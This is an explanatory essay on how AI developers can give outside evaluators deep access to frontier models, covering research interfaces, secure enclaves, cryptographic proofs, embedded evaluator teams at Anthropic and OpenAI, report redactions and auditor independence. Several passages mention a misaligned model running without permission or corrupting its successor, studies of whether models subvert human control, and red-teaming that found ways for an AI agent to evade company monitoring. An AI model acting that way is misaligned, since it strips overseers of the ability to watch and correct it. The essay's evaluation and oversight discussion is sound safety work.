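General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build the atomic bomb, made compartmentalization the center of its security. He argued in his memoir that it also made the work more efficient, because people concentrated on their own jobs. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, argued after the war that it had delayed the bomb by keeping related facts from the scientists who could have put them together. Both men had firm opinions about how to run the project, and nobody can test whether it would have gone faster with less compartmentalization.

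The physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy created a danger at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers didn't know what the material was for or how it behaved in large quantities, and they were storing it in ways that could have set off a nuclear chain reaction. Scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had to get permission to explain the physics before the plant could correct the problem. Clearance rules could likewise keep a developer's engineers from explaining why an AI test failed.

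Espionage at Los Alamos can be used to argue for or against restrictions. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on fairly open discussion among its scientists, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter limits on sharing information within the laboratory might have reduced what Fuchs could learn. But Fuchs had passed the security checks, and he worked directly on the physics of that bomb, so he would have needed much of the same information under any rules.

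The Manhattan Project's leaders had to build a weapon and could roughly predict which specialists needed which facts. AI safety researchers often look for problems that nobody has described yet, so it is much harder to decide in advance what each of them needs to know.

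## Ways to give deep access while protecting the model

A developer can let outside researchers study a model's internals without giving them a copy of the weights. It can run their code on its own servers, use protected hardware, supply mathematical proofs about the model, or bring the researchers into its offices.

### Running outside code on the developer's servers

With a research interface, the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators send in programs. For example, a program might ask the model 10,000 questions, record the activations and train a probe to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. The server runs the program and sends back the probe. Evaluators can use almost every white-box method this way, including fine-tuning with a custom loss function.

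The developer has to control what leaves the server, since a program that can read the weights can also hide them in its output. Suppose a model computes 10,000 numbers at each of 100 layers for every token, and each number takes two bytes. The activations for one token take up 2 megabytes. For 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each, they take up 30,000 gigabytes, 30 times the size of a trillion-weight model's weights. A download limit high enough for all those activations would also let evaluators download the weights. But a simple probe for one layer needs only about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes. Evaluators should therefore do their analysis on the server and take away only the results. Smuggling out the weights would take almost three years at a limit of one gigabyte a day.

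The limit is a nuisance in exploratory work, where researchers often want to browse raw data before they know what to measure. A remote connection also gives hackers another way in. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft and tampering among the dangers, and recommend combining technical protections with nondisclosure agreements and other contracts. The evaluator also takes a risk, because a developer that can read the submitted code can learn what the evaluator is testing for.

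Providing deep access mainly takes engineering time, because companies design the software that runs their models to answer customers quickly, and it normally discards activations as soon as it has used them. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already offers deep access to open-weight models. Developers of closed models have so far offered only parts of it, such as fine-tuning.

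### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer's processor and memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The developer and the evaluator first agree on a program. The enclave loads it, and the chip signs a "fingerprint", a short code that would change if anyone altered the program. Each side checks the fingerprint and then sends a key. The enclave uses the keys to decrypt the weights and the test questions, runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. This lets the evaluator test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions.

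Some enclave systems need all the parties online at once, because the enclave can't decrypt anything until it has every key. A careful developer may also want to approve each run, so that nobody can reuse its weights for a purpose it hasn't agreed to. Other systems divide a key, or the calculation itself, among the parties, and stop if one disconnects. If three parties' systems each work 95 percent of the time and fail independently, all three are available only about 86 percent of the time (0.95^3). This downtime is a serious drawback for an evaluator who has three days with a model.

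An enclave can run any method that both sides agree to include in the program, including white-box methods. It suits a fixed set of tests much better than open-ended research, because every change to the program needs a new agreement. An enclave that handles classified questions still needs an authority to operate.

Enclaves slow a model down far less than cryptographic proofs do, but both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secrets from commercial enclaves by attaching equipment to the computer's memory, so whoever houses the machine has some advantage over the other side. No developer seems to have announced a test of a closed frontier model's internals inside an enclave.

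### Cryptographic proofs

An evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to trust that the developer is running the right one. A zero-knowledge proof can replace some of that trust. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights before the test starts. With each answer, it then provides a proof that the weights matching that fingerprint generated it, which reveals nothing else about the weights. After release, the developer could use the same fingerprint to show that customers are getting the model the evaluator tested.

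Proofs show which model answered, but they don't restore any research method, and the evaluator still has to find out whether the model is dangerous. They also take a lot of computing. A system called zkLLM, published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, proofs for 30,000 answers would take more than ten months on one machine, and a trillion-weight model would take far longer.

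Spot checks would take less time than proving every answer. The developer could commit to all 30,000 answers, and the evaluator could then ask for proofs of 300 chosen at random. If another model had produced 1 percent of the answers, the sample would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The 300 proofs would take a little over three days for the smaller model. This would catch widespread substitution but would probably miss a developer that replaced only a handful of damaging answers.

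### Supervised work on site

Evaluators can also travel to the developer's offices and use its computers, while staff supervise the work and check what leaves the building. They can use any method the developer allows and change their plans as results come in. When something fails, they can ask the engineer who built it. The weights never leave the company, but visitors can still remember what they saw. This arrangement requires travel, equipment and employees' time for supervision.

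In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an evaluation team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could analyze information too sensitive even for them and give them a summary. That would keep the information secret, but the evaluators would need a way to check that the summary hadn't left out anything important.

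Evaluators can reassure developers by protecting their confidential information well. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before its release misses some of the worst dangers. While only its developer is using it, a misaligned model could start running without permission or try to corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on whether the developer monitors every use of the model and how its staff respond to warnings. As an example, Apollo says tests of the final version couldn't have caught an incident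 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, so they can study how it trains, monitors and uses its models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give them ongoing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

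Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, each assigned a subject. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's.

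Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. It gets access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice if they did.

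Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plans for the other two. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and has tentatively agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

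| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for six people | One subject area for each group; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
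| Delay | METR published its November reports a week after its work at the company ended | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the groups and also approves Transluce's individual staff |

Under its terms, Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

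The Transluce restriction matters more because it covers the models that outsiders know least about. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full report. If Transluce finds a serious problem in an internal-only model, it can tell that committee and OpenAI, but not the public.

### What METR could publish

METR's first long assessment at Anthropic shows that embedded evaluators can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or 28 person-weeks, much more than a typical pre-release test. The evaluators held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment, although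 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. An evaluator who could only query the finished models could not have studied what caused the acceleration.

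But readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the terms may have changed during the assessment.

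This was less of a problem in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The difference makes sense, because an evaluator who sees more of a company's secrets has more that it can't publish. Deeper access can therefore improve the evaluator's judgment without making that judgment easier for others to verify.

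Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the complete report in late November. White (2026) refused for the company on December 4 because the missing material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic will find that request harder to refuse on the same grounds, since competitors would see a confidential copy only if someone leaked it.

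### How much assurance an audit gives

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues could help readers judge how much to trust a conclusion they can't check. At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a single system. At AAL-2, they get more non-public information, take less of it on trust and look at the company as a whole. By AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware might eventually help, because auditors could use them to check claims instead of taking the company's word.

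Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, since it used interviews and internal records to answer a question about the whole company. But a full audit under the AAL scheme would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction. METR's work covered only one subject, and Transluce's pilot is narrower still.

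The proposal also recommends that each audit state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and expire when those conditions change. A conclusion about a model may be wrong within days if the developer changes the software around it. Several members of the large team behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted it.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

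In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before anyone knows which standards the auditors will apply.

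Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments. It isn't clear how much the other companies will let their auditors see. "Outside auditor" could mean a team like METR's, with months of access to internal data, or an accounting firm that checks whether a company has written down its procedures. The accord will add much more to safety testing if the January standards settle how much access auditors get.

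### Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

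There is some evidence that evaluators still criticize companies that give them access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers with deep access found, within three weeks, several ways for an AI agent to avoid the company's monitoring.

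These are encouraging but fairly easy tests of independence. OpenAI could fix its monitoring, and METR's warning about the threshold came with a finding of low risk. No embedded evaluator seems to have publicly concluded that a company should stop training its best model. A company would be most tempted to end the arrangement after such a conclusion, and an evaluator that expected this might soften its findings to keep its access.

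METR and Transluce don't take payment for their embedded work, which removes one source of pressure but not the fear of losing access. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would use government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A simpler protection would be a contract requiring the company to give several months' notice and a public reason before ending an evaluator's access. None of these measures would equal the legal power of a bank regulator or the European AI Office.

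### Researchers who don't get a desk

Embedding also helps very few people directly. METR has six staff at Anthropic and Apollo will have six at OpenAI, while a professor or student elsewhere still has only the public model and perhaps a small grant. Developers are likely to choose groups they already know, which makes it harder for someone with an unfamiliar method to show that it works.

Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Other companies could then copy safety measures that work. Scientists outside the industry could form their own views of the danger and judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to rely on friendly ones.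 The redactions in METR's report six weeks later show how far a developer can limit such publication.

Embedded teams may find it easier to share their methods than their evidence. A team could publish a test it developed on a closed model for others to run on open models, without revealing anything about the company's training. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Transluce already builds open tools for this kind of research and says it supports wider access for other researchers.

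A research interface could serve far more people than an office can, since a hundred groups could submit programs to the same server. Developers could start by offering the internals of models they have already replaced. A thief would gain less from these models, and university groups would have time to learn the system without a release deadline. The results might not hold for the newest model, but researchers would at least be studying a recent frontier model.
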